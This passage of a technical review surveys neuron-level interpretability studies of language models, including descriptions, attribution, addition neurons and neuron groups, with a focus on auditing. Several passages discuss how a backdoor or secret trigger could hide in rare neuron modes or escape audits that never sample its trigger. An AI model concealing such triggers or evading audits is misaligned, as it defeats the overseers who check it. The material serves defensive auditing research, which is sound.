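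An average loss can hide large local effects. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the average loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058 per token. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and their probability would fall to about 1/330 of its former value. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour should therefore check the tokens on which that behaviour occurs.

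Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which both of the neuron's readings are negative. A strongly negative gate lets little through, so many of these activations are small, and a rule that keeps only the largest would delete them. If reasoning needs some of them, deleting them damaged that particular ability even though average loss rose only slightly.

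The neurons had most of their effect on later computation when their activations were extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The researchers could also describe these activations more precisely than weaker ones, which is convenient for auditors.

### Modes

Tigges and colleagues ask how many different functions a neuron performs, rather than whether all the texts that activate it are about the same thing. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the neuron's output. These connections form a small circuit around the neuron. They then cluster the circuits from many activations and call each cluster a mode. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same function in both.

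Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

A rare mode hardly affects a neuron's average importance, but it may be what an auditor is looking for. If training had also made a Colorado neuron help respond to a secret trigger, its dominant mode would still be Colorado. The number of modes also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one, just as the number of ensembles in a brain recording depends on the clustering method.

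Tigges and colleagues include a set of random directions in their analysis as a baseline. If ten neurons with one mode each contribute equally to a random direction, its score can be high for ten different reasons. Random directions should therefore have many more modes than neurons if neurons are natural units, and a similar number if the model's features have no special relation to the neuron axes. The baseline can also show whether a clustering method merges too much, because such a method would find a single mode in random directions as well.

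Modes make the choice between single neurons and groups less stark. The unit is still one neuron, but its modes are defined by the other neurons it works with. An auditor who reads only the Colorado neuron learns what it usually does, but has to look at those other neurons to tell whether a particular activation relates to Colorado or to tornadoes.

### Predicting, imitating and triggering a neuron

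The Goodfire team used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a second model received a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes the task fairly easy. Volunteers in the image experiments could similarly tell fish from dogs without noticing what a unit responded to. The description "Colorado" will separate passages about Denver from passages about cookery and tax law even if the neuron responds to any western state. A harder test would include passages about other western states, such as Utah.

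The judge's accuracy would also be less useful in a search through ordinary text. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and that the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but would also flag 4,995 of the others. Fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. An auditor with access to the model can measure the neuron directly, so the purpose of the test is to check the neuron's label.

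The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which harmed the model's predictions, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the neuron's description, token by token. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. If only 80% of the damage could be reversed, for instance, that would be about 58% of the total. A description that passes this test contains much of the information that the rest of the model uses from the neuron.

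In the last test, a model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because memorised examples would not be enough to do it. However, the test mainly checks whether the description covers something that activates the neuron, and is weaker evidence of whether it covers everything that does.

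### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the model's output. They used a method called the J-lens to translate each neuron's output vector into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

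Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how it works. One nudges the residual stream at some layer ℓ and records how the final layer moves in response. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix, Jℓ, that describes the layer's typical influence on the final one. A second matrix, the unembedding U, converts the final layer into a score for every token. For a neuron with output vector v, the scores are therefore

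s = U Jℓ v.

The neuron typically promotes the highest-scoring tokens when its activation is positive. A negative activation reverses the sign of every score.

The sign of the activation matters for the John neuron. Its gate opens only when its other reading is negative, so its substantial activations are all negative. An auditor who translated v without checking the sign would get the words the neuron suppresses.

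This neuron fires wherever the name John would be useful, including in texts on password cracking and on the Bible. Those places share no common topic, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it can also be correctly described as having one simple function when judged by its output.

A fixed output vector doesn't guarantee that a neuron is consistent by this standard, because the vector could itself be a mixture. If v were the sum of a direction for cats and a direction for cars, the neuron would promote both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel whichever was wrong. Superposition could produce such neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

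This is strong evidence against the idea that neurons usually write jumbled mixtures, at least for concepts that the lens can translate. The lens works best for concepts that correspond to words. Gurnee and colleagues describe those concepts as a small part of what a model represents, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron that affects later neurons without promoting any particular word could have important effects that its translation doesn't show. The matrix Jℓ is also an average over prompts, so the translation may be wrong in a context where the neuron's effect is unusual.

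A neuron's output alone does not explain why it fired. From "promotes John", an auditor cannot tell whether the model was recalling a hacking tool or a Gospel, and "promotes yes" would be even less informative. An auditor needs descriptions of both when the neuron fires and what it adds. Shone and Dunlap combine the two in the second part of their work, which applies neurons to safety tasks. They call a neuron a context-gated steering vector because the context determines when and how strongly the model adds the vector.

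### Shared meanings across layers and facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Several earlier studies had suggested that each layer represents concepts in its own way, which would make it difficult to relate neurons in different layers.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier studies. The contents of the residual stream change with every layer, but the direction for a given concept can stay the same. If it does, an auditor can directly compare the outputs of neurons in layers 10 and 20, which makes it much easier to recognise a neuron group that spans different layers.

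The last objection Shone and Dunlap examined was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could still read how the model recalled it.

Tests on single neurons can miss neurons that matter as a group. Suppose the right answer's score is 6 points ahead of the next best answer's, and ten neurons each contribute 1 point to that lead. Removing five or fewer of them leaves the answer unchanged, but removing seven changes it. An auditor who tested the ten separately would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. An auditor can read a fact of this kind from individual neurons, but has to remove a group of them to change the answer.

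### Larger models need more neurons

Readable neurons are less useful if an auditor has to read a great many of them. With the Goodfire paper's 2.9% rise in loss as the budget, the pattern that inneratom-ai found in Gemma 3 (a falling share of neurons but a rising number) also held in the other three families of dense models, which have no experts and use every neuron in a layer on every token:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
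|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increases are not directly comparable, because the Gemma models cover a 100-fold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold range. In every family, the number of neurons grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Factors other than size also matter, since the smallest Granite model needed more neurons than the largest OLMo model.

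These figures measure sparsity, not whether anyone can read the neurons. They do show how much a small unexplained share could matter. If 2 to 4% of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model had no good explanation, about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons would be unexplained on every token.

How many neurons an auditor must understand depends on the audit. To explain one known behaviour, an auditor can use attribution to find the neurons that matter for it. Arora and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement suggests that there may be few of them. To rule out a hidden computation without knowing what it might be, the auditor would have to account for far more of the active neurons. Automated descriptions make that possible in principle, but each description would have to be good enough for the auditor to notice something odd.

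### Whether routing makes neurons look cleaner

The Goodfire results may look better than they should because the model is a mixture of experts. The router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron in that expert may process only a narrow range of text. If an expert received only numbers, each of its neurons would appear to specialise in numbers.

inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with K-means clustering made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those two models therefore came from the sorting. Nobody has yet run the check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

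Routing cannot explain all the favourable evidence, because some of it comes from dense models, which have no routing. The 90% estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, and Shone and Dunlap used Llama-3.1-8B. Cammarata also reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar. The routing objection applies mainly to the sparsity and description results of Tigges and colleagues.

Their sparsity figure needs a further correction because the ablation left out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to 18%. The model is still sparse, since keeping the strongest 12% of the shared and chosen experts' neurons, ranked together, is enough to stay within the same budget.

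### Dependence on the test text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that any verdict on neurons depends on the text that researchers use to test them. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in new situations, and success on familiar text is weak evidence that it can. A simple standard would be whether an explanation of the model predicts its behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

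The essay lists kinds of text that would make harder tests: patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, random words, "glitch" tokens that make some models behave erratically, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An auditor would care most about the last two, because they are where a model's behaviour is most likely to differ from its instructions.

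Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work that supports this concern, in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. Goodfire's agents partly addressed it by writing text to activate neurons, and the descriptions worked on these passages from outside the corpus. But an agent that writes text to match a description is unlikely to find an input that activates the neuron and that the description doesn't cover. Recording neurons during attempted jailbreaks and comparing their activity with the existing descriptions would be a more direct test.

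### Potts, Hilton and Nanda on the larger claim

The essay attracted far more attention than interpretability research usually does. In *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, Landymore (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised it and that a researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history".

Several specialists were unimpressed by the essay. According to the *Media Monitor* summary of MIT Technology Review's article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts commented in October, before the two technical studies appeared. Those studies partly address the first complaint by providing numbers and interventions, where the essay had mostly examples. The second complaint still applies, because understanding one neuron is not enough to explain how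 thousands of them produce a decision.

Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' internal computation that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function a person can state. Explaining a model's inner workings would also require explaining how its attention blocks and neurons combine to produce each output, and neuron labels provide only a small part of that explanation.

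Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changes the overall prospects for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reports his objection that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. The objection is fair insofar as the 90% figure includes neurons with offshoots and leaves out many weak activations. It applies less to the detection and simulation tests, which use a description to make predictions that can turn out wrong.

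Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He accepts that readable neurons would not be a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

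## Neuron groups behind chosen tasks in language models

To study how neurons combine to produce an answer, researchers can choose a task, find the neurons that matter for it and change them together. Arora and colleagues did this for grammar and geography by estimating how much each neuron contributes to the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the part of a Llama model's residual stream that holds the sum, then found 28 neurons that the model uses to add. Shafran and colleagues chose a sample of text instead of a task and looked for neurons that tend to be active together.

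### Estimating the effect of every neuron at once

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all. Measuring the effect of removing each neuron would take a separate run of the model per neuron. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together.

Arora and colleagues used pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". Let m be the score the model gives the right verb minus the score it gives the wrong one. If a neuron's activation is a on the first phrase and a′ on the second, a simple estimate of its contribution is

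(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a.

The derivative measures how much m changes when the activation changes slightly. If the activation rises from 1 to 3 and the derivative is 0.5, the neuron's estimated effect on m is 2 × 0.5 = 1. One backward pass gives the derivative for every neuron.

This estimate fails when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose a neuron adds its activation to m, but never more than 1. At an activation of 2 the derivative is zero, so the neuron gets no credit, although setting it to zero would lower m by 1. Integrated Gradients, the usual remedy, averages the derivative over several points between the two activations. Here the derivative is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is ½ and the credit is ½ × 2 = 1, which is correct. The method requires one backward pass for each point.

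RelP, short for relevance patching, replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. In the example, an activation of 2 produces an output of 1, so RelP treats the step as multiplication by ½. This again gives a credit of 1, but calculating it takes only one backward pass. In a transformer, RelP holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of the gating function fixed at their current values.

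Gated neurons need a further correction because their activation is the product of two readings. If the readings are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. The derivative with respect to the first reading is 2, so its credit is 3 × 2 = 6, and the second reading's credit is also 6. The credits would add up to 12, twice the actual activation, so RelP halves both.

These scores are still estimates, because removing a neuron would also change the quantities that RelP holds fixed. Arora and colleagues therefore used RelP only to choose neurons, and tested the chosen set on the original model.

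### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

The test sentences came in four patterns, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each pattern, the researchers ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 others. A neuron that matters at two token positions counts as two units.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness was close to 1 and completeness close to 0, so these neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

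Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same model. With Integrated Gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. With RelP, neuron and SAE circuits of similar size were about equally faithful and complete. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in two Gemma 2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters. If anything, the SAEs had an advantage, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit, even though that error is a whole vector of whatever the SAE failed to capture and has no label.

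Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output are much larger than circuits built from neurons, partly because a neuron's output vector generally has thousands of nonzero coordinates, so a computation that needs one neuron can involve thousands of coordinates. A few neurons also had very high attribution scores, while the scores of output coordinates were less extreme, so it took many more coordinates to account for the same effect.

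The positions of the neurons fit a plausible account of how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. In the sentence about secretaries, the important neurons at the word "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons were in the final layers and affected the form of the verb.

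Even a short list of neurons can require a long explanation. Arora and colleagues also tried to identify the connections between neurons, and they needed about 100,000 to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A language model can find the capital of the state that contains Dallas in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving Austin. Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answers this question and found 257 neurons with high attribution. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Two groups represented the ideas of a capital and a state, two represented Dallas and Texas, one promoted the names of capitals, and one promoted "Austin". Anthropic researchers had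 used a learned dictionary to find the same six categories in a different model.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named another state's capital. This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, so Austin" would not be expected to answer with another capital.

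Changing the strength of a single neuron in the group that promotes capitals made the model name the state instead of the capital on most of a set of 50 questions about capitals. Groups therefore differ in how evenly their effect is spread across neurons. An auditor who tested neurons one at a time would have found this neuron, but would not find an important one behind a fact that ten neurons support equally.

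The six-group account is much simpler than the full circuit, covering only 23 of its 257 neurons (9%). The researchers chose those 23 partly because their descriptions made sense. They had also removed 12 neurons that were active on every task. An auditor looking for an unexpected step in the reasoning would have to examine the other 234.

### Locating the sum in the residual stream

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary addition problems. They started with a subspace instead of neurons, using distributed alignment search to look for a few directions that together hold one variable in a proposed account of the computation, such as the starting month.

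The search works by swapping. Let h be the residual stream for one question and h′ the stream for another. If the columns of a matrix R are k directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, then

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

replaces the part of h that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of h′, and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R until the swap has the predicted effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

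Just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months did so 98% of the time. Just after that block, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but the researchers could now swap the result itself with 85% success. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

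The subspace for the result held an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied its contents from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month. The model tended to answer February when they copied the contents from 6 + 8 into a question about months. Later layers must convert 14 to February, though the researchers do not explain how.

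This explains some of the model's mistakes. On questions that added as many as 24 months to a starting month, the model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it was higher. When it got a question wrong, copying the subspace into an addition problem still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. This suggests the model had often computed the sum but failed to convert it to a month. For "twenty months after October", that would mean reaching 30 but not turning it into June.

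Layer 18 computes the sum at the last token, but the researchers could not reliably detect a circle there until layers 22 to 25. An auditor who looked only at the geometry could easily have concluded that the model finds the answer by moving around a circle, because it does represent the months as a circle at the token that names the month.

### The 28 neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write to the addition subspace. For a neuron with output vector v, they calculated

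ω = ‖Rᵀv‖ / ‖v‖,

which is 1 if v lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. For a random vector and a subspace of 16 dimensions out of 4,096, ω would be about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 scored above 0.4. The neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours were all among these 28, apart from one neuron for hours.

The researchers tested the group by removing it, and by keeping it while removing every other neuron in the layer. Accuracy changed as follows on additions of numbers up to 100 and on calendar questions within one cycle:

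| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |

The group is therefore close to sufficient within its layer, and the large drop after its removal shows that the layer matters. But the model still did much better than chance without the 28 neurons, so other neurons must contribute. When only the 28 remained, most of the new addition mistakes involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.4 by eye and suspect that it excluded some neurons that handle large sums.

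The neurons represent a sum as points on several circles. A circle with period T places the number n at the point (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T). The numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point on the circle with period 10, so that circle records the last digit. The 28 neurons divide into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster writes to its own circle, and the clusters' output vectors are at right angles to each other.

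Gated neurons are well suited to adding on a dial, because the formula for the cosine of a sum consists of products:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

A gated neuron multiplies two readings, so it can combine one from each number. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons worked roughly this way. In one of them, the gate responded when the starting hour was a multiple of five, and the other reading responded when the number of hours to add was 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each neuron adds a vector, and the vectors in a cluster sum to one that points to roughly the right position on the dial, which no single neuron computes alone.

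The cluster with period 2 has only two neurons, which separate odd sums from even ones. Their output vectors are almost identical, but the neuron for even sums always has a negative activation, so it pushes in the opposite direction. Removing both neurons made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer, such as the month before or after the correct one.

### One mechanism described twice

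The subspace and the group of neurons describe the same computation. The model puts the sum in the subspace, where an auditor can read or replace it. The auditor can study the neurons to learn how the sum gets there and which weights an engineer would have to change.

The neuron group and the subspace also help to check each other. A freely chosen subspace can pass a swapping test for the wrong reason, like the supposed "medicine" direction that worked only by activating a normally silent neuron. Removing the 28 neurons avoids that risk because it changes components the model was already using. The subspace explains why these neurons belong together, since they all write to it. An auditor who found them by attribution alone might not have noticed this.

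Editing the dials was harder than removing neurons. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the dials on addition problems, then used the probes to set new sums in the calendar questions. On average this produced the intended answers, which is strong evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. But they had to make the signal ten times its usual size, and the edit largely failed on some questions. They also could not determine which number the model assigns to each weekday, since one experiment worked best with Monday as 5 and another with Saturday as 0.

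Results on other wordings of the questions were mixed. On a reworded question about weekdays, the model was 98% accurate with only the 28 neurons kept and 50% accurate with them removed. On a question about the time of a flight, the intact model was 39% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 20% with only the 28 neurons kept and to 23% with them removed, so the group was no longer sufficient for that wording.

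### Groups of neurons that are active together

Shafran and colleagues had no particular answer to explain. They recorded the neurons of one layer while a model read a set of sentences, and put the activations in a matrix A with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) to approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, a list of weights over the neurons. Each column of Y gives the strength of every feature on one token. Y has no negative entries, so a token's activations are a sum of features, which are never subtracted. Weights in Z can be negative because neurons can have negative activations. The algorithm alternately adjusts Z and Y to reduce the error, and keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each feature, which leaves about 143 neurons per feature in Llama-3.1-8B.

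Suppose four neurons have activations (2, 2, 2, 0) on "Monday" and (1, 1, 0, 1) on "Sunday". Two features reproduce these activations exactly: (1, 1, 1, 0) with strength 2 on "Monday", and (1, 1, 0, 1) with strength 1 on "Sunday". The two features share the first two neurons, and each has one neuron of its own.

Three features would also reproduce it exactly: (1, 1, 0, 0) for days in general, (0, 0, 1, 0) for Monday and (0, 0, 0, 1) for Sunday. An analyst cannot tell from the activations alone whether "day" is a feature in its own right or a part that other features share. The answer depends on how many features the analyst asks for, much as an SAE's features depend on its dictionary size.

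The researchers tested whether features had accurate descriptions. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the text that activated it most, then write five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better, about the same as for public SAEs. The test was fairly easy because the other sentences were on unrelated topics.

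SNMF features steered models better than SAE features in every layer tested. The researchers added each feature to a model as it continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the results for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. SNMF features often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes the average activation on sentences about a concept and subtracts the average on other sentences. But the scores were low. On a scale up to 2, SNMF in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.10 in the first layer and 0.45 in layer 23, the best of the five layers tested.

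The comparison also does not establish that SNMF would beat SAEs in general. The public SAEs were trained on large amounts of text, while the SNMF features came from 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 concepts. Shafran and colleagues also trained small SAEs on the same 200 sentences, but the training was unstable with so little data. SNMF can therefore find usable groups in a sample far too small for an SAE, which could help an auditor who has only a few examples of a behaviour.

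### Shared and exclusive neurons

The features for the seven days of the week overlapped in much the same way as the two in the example. They shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days.

Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the score of each day's name. Some of the results were:

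| Neurons amplified | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.4 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Exclusive to Monday | +2.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Exclusive to Thursday | −0.9 | +0.6 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Exclusive to Saturday | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |

The core promotes all the days, while each day's exclusive neurons mostly promote that day and suppress the others. If the effects add, amplifying the core and Monday's exclusive neurons together would raise Monday by 7.8 and Thursday by 4.6. The difference of 3.2 would multiply Monday's odds relative to Thursday by about 25. The core raises both days equally, so amplifying it alone could not make the model favor one over the other.

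This helps explain why a neuron can seem to have several meanings. A core neuron takes part in seven features, but "day of the week" describes it well. An auditor who removed it to suppress "Monday" would probably affect the other six days too. However, the researchers amplified the neurons and did not remove them, so the experiment shows that these neurons can promote the names of days, but not that GPT-2 needs them to do so.

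Shafran and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond weekdays by applying SNMF again to the features it had found. This merged specific features into broader ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 words that a broad feature promoted most included 46% of the words that its more specific features promoted, compared with 5% for features paired at random. The researchers suggest that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect how the model itself builds specific concepts from shared parts.

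### Between single neurons and free directions

A group can represent a computation that no single neuron performs, such as finding a position on a dial. A group is also harder to overfit than a direction. Suppose an auditor picks any 28 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adds up their activations with equal weights and applies a fixed cut-off. There are about 2²⁸⁹ such groups, too few to reproduce every yes-or-no labelling of more than about 289 examples. A direction in the same space, with a freely chosen weight for each neuron, can fit almost any labelling of 14,000 examples.

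Methods used in practice have less of this protection. SNMF adjusts the weights within each group, and Feucht and colleagues chose their neurons using a subspace with 16 × 4,096 adjustable numbers. The groups from both methods still need testing on new examples and by ablation, as any direction does.

The choice of task also affects which neurons qualify. The grammar experiment measured the difference between the scores of two verb forms. A neuron that raised both scores by 3 points would get no credit, even if the model would not produce a verb without it. For the questions about capitals, Arora and colleagues used the total score of the five most likely next words, which requires neither a contrasting question nor a known answer. An auditor could use the same measure on any suspicious output, but would first need a prompt that produces it. A model with a secret trigger may never show the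 behaviour on the prompts an auditor tries.

Distributed alignment search needs even more prior knowledge, because the researcher must specify a variable and predict what swapping its value will do. Researchers can do this for variables such as a month or a sum, but not for a hidden goal whose content they don't know.

A label drawn from one task can also be misleading. Someone who had studied only calendar questions might have called the addition neurons "month neurons" and missed their role in arithmetic. When Arora and colleagues traced addition problems, they found a neuron in layer 21 that almost perfectly distinguished sums ending in 1 from all others. However, its automatic description, based on ordinary text, referred to the word "and" before lists. Either the description is poor or the neuron also has a function outside arithmetic. If it has both functions, removing it to change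 how the model adds could also change how the model writes lists.

SNMF doesn't require choosing a task, but it can only find groups of neurons that are active in the sample. Shafran and colleagues extracted at most 400 features from their 200 sentences, and leave open whether the method would work with thousands. Sentences about 20 harmless concepts are unlikely to activate the neurons behind a hidden behaviour, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a much broader sample.

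## Searching Llama-3.1-8B for neuron groups without choosing a task

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could in principle remove every possible group of neurons in turn and see what changes. The six Llama neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" show why this is hopeless. They sit in six layers, which have 86,016 neurons between them, and the number of groups of six in those layers is

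(86,016 × 86,015 × … × 86,011) / 720 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶.

At a billion tests a second, testing every candidate group would take about 18 billion years. The auditor would also need to know in advance which layers to search and how large the group is.

Shilov and colleagues found these six neurons, and thousands of other groups, without choosing a task or trying combinations of neurons. They recorded which neurons mattered for the next token on ten million prompts, grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered on the same prompts, and then tested the groups by removing neurons.

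### Which neurons matter on each prompt

Half the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. The researchers added about 500,000 prompts, such as computer code and quiz questions, in which they expected small groups of neurons to matter.

They scored every neuron at the last token of each prompt. If ŷ is the model's most likely next token and h is the neuron's activation, the score is

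|h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|.

This score estimates how much the log-probability of ŷ would change if the neuron's activation were set to zero. For example, an activation of 2 and a derivative of −0.3 give a score of 0.6. The score is an absolute value, so a neuron can score highly whether it supports or opposes the top prediction. Like the measure that Arora and colleagues used for questions about capitals, it can be computed without a contrasting prompt.

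A plain derivative can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off, a problem that Integrated Gradients and RelP address. The researchers checked their score, which takes less compute than those methods, on arithmetic prompts. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included between 61% and 93% of the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found, depending on the task. All the derivatives shrink together when the model is almost certain of the next token, but this doesn't affect the selection, because the researchers keep the top five neurons in each layer however small their scores are.

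### A graph of neurons that matter together

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, which gives 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where the scores were spread over more neurons. They then built a graph with neurons as nodes, and joined two neurons with an edge if both were in the top five of their layers on the same prompts unusually often.

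Raw counts would mostly pick out neurons that matter everywhere, so the researchers weight each edge by a z-score, which measures how far, in standard deviations, a count exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies predict. Two unrelated neurons that each appear on 10,000 of the ten million prompts would appear together on about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. If they appeared together on 60, the z-score would be about 16. Two unrelated neurons that each appear on a million prompts would appear together on about 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 300, so a count of 100,500 would give a z-score below 2. An edge requires a z-score of at least 8, so only the rarer pair would get an edge.

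An edge also requires two neurons to work together on at least five of the ten million prompts, however important they are on fewer. If a model has a secret trigger that never occurs in the text, the search has no evidence for grouping the neurons behind it.

At the other extreme, 17 neurons were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts. The researchers call these neurons "always on" and remove them from the groups.

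### Dividing the graph into groups

They divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden*. Leiden guarantees that every group is connected, meaning that a path of edges within the group joins any two members. The older Louvain algorithm doesn't guarantee this, and in experiments by Traag and colleagues, as many as 16% of its groups were disconnected.

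The algorithm looks for the division of the graph with the highest value of

H = Σ_c [e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2],

where n_c is the number of neurons in group c and e_c is the total weight of the edges inside it. Each pair of neurons in a group costs γ, whether or not an edge joins them. Merging a group of a neurons with a group of b neurons changes H by w − γab, where w is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. A merger therefore raises H only if the average weight between their members is above γ.

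For example, suppose two groups of three neurons have an average weight of 300 within each group and 100 between them. There are nine pairs between the groups, so w is 900. With γ = 64, merging them changes H by 900 − 576 = 324, so they form one group of six. With γ = 128, the change is 900 − 1,152 = −252, so they stay separate. With γ = 512, even the groups of three break up into single neurons.

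No single value of γ suits every mechanism. Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six values, doubling from 32 to 1,024, and pooled all the groups of up to 128 neurons. The best single value, 256, would have given little more than half of the coverage they reached, while eight further values added less than 0.1 percentage points of coverage. A group's boundaries therefore depend on γ, even though the edges come from the model's behaviour. Leiden also makes some mergers at random, so an auditor should rerun it with different seeds to see which groups recur, as Paulo and Belrose did with SAEs.

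### Three causal tests

Neurons can matter on the same prompts without doing the same job, so a group at this stage is only a candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on nearly nine million new prompts. For a group and a set S of the layers it occupies, they set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence between the original and the altered predictions:

| Test | Neurons removed from the layers in S | KL divergence needed to pass |
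|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
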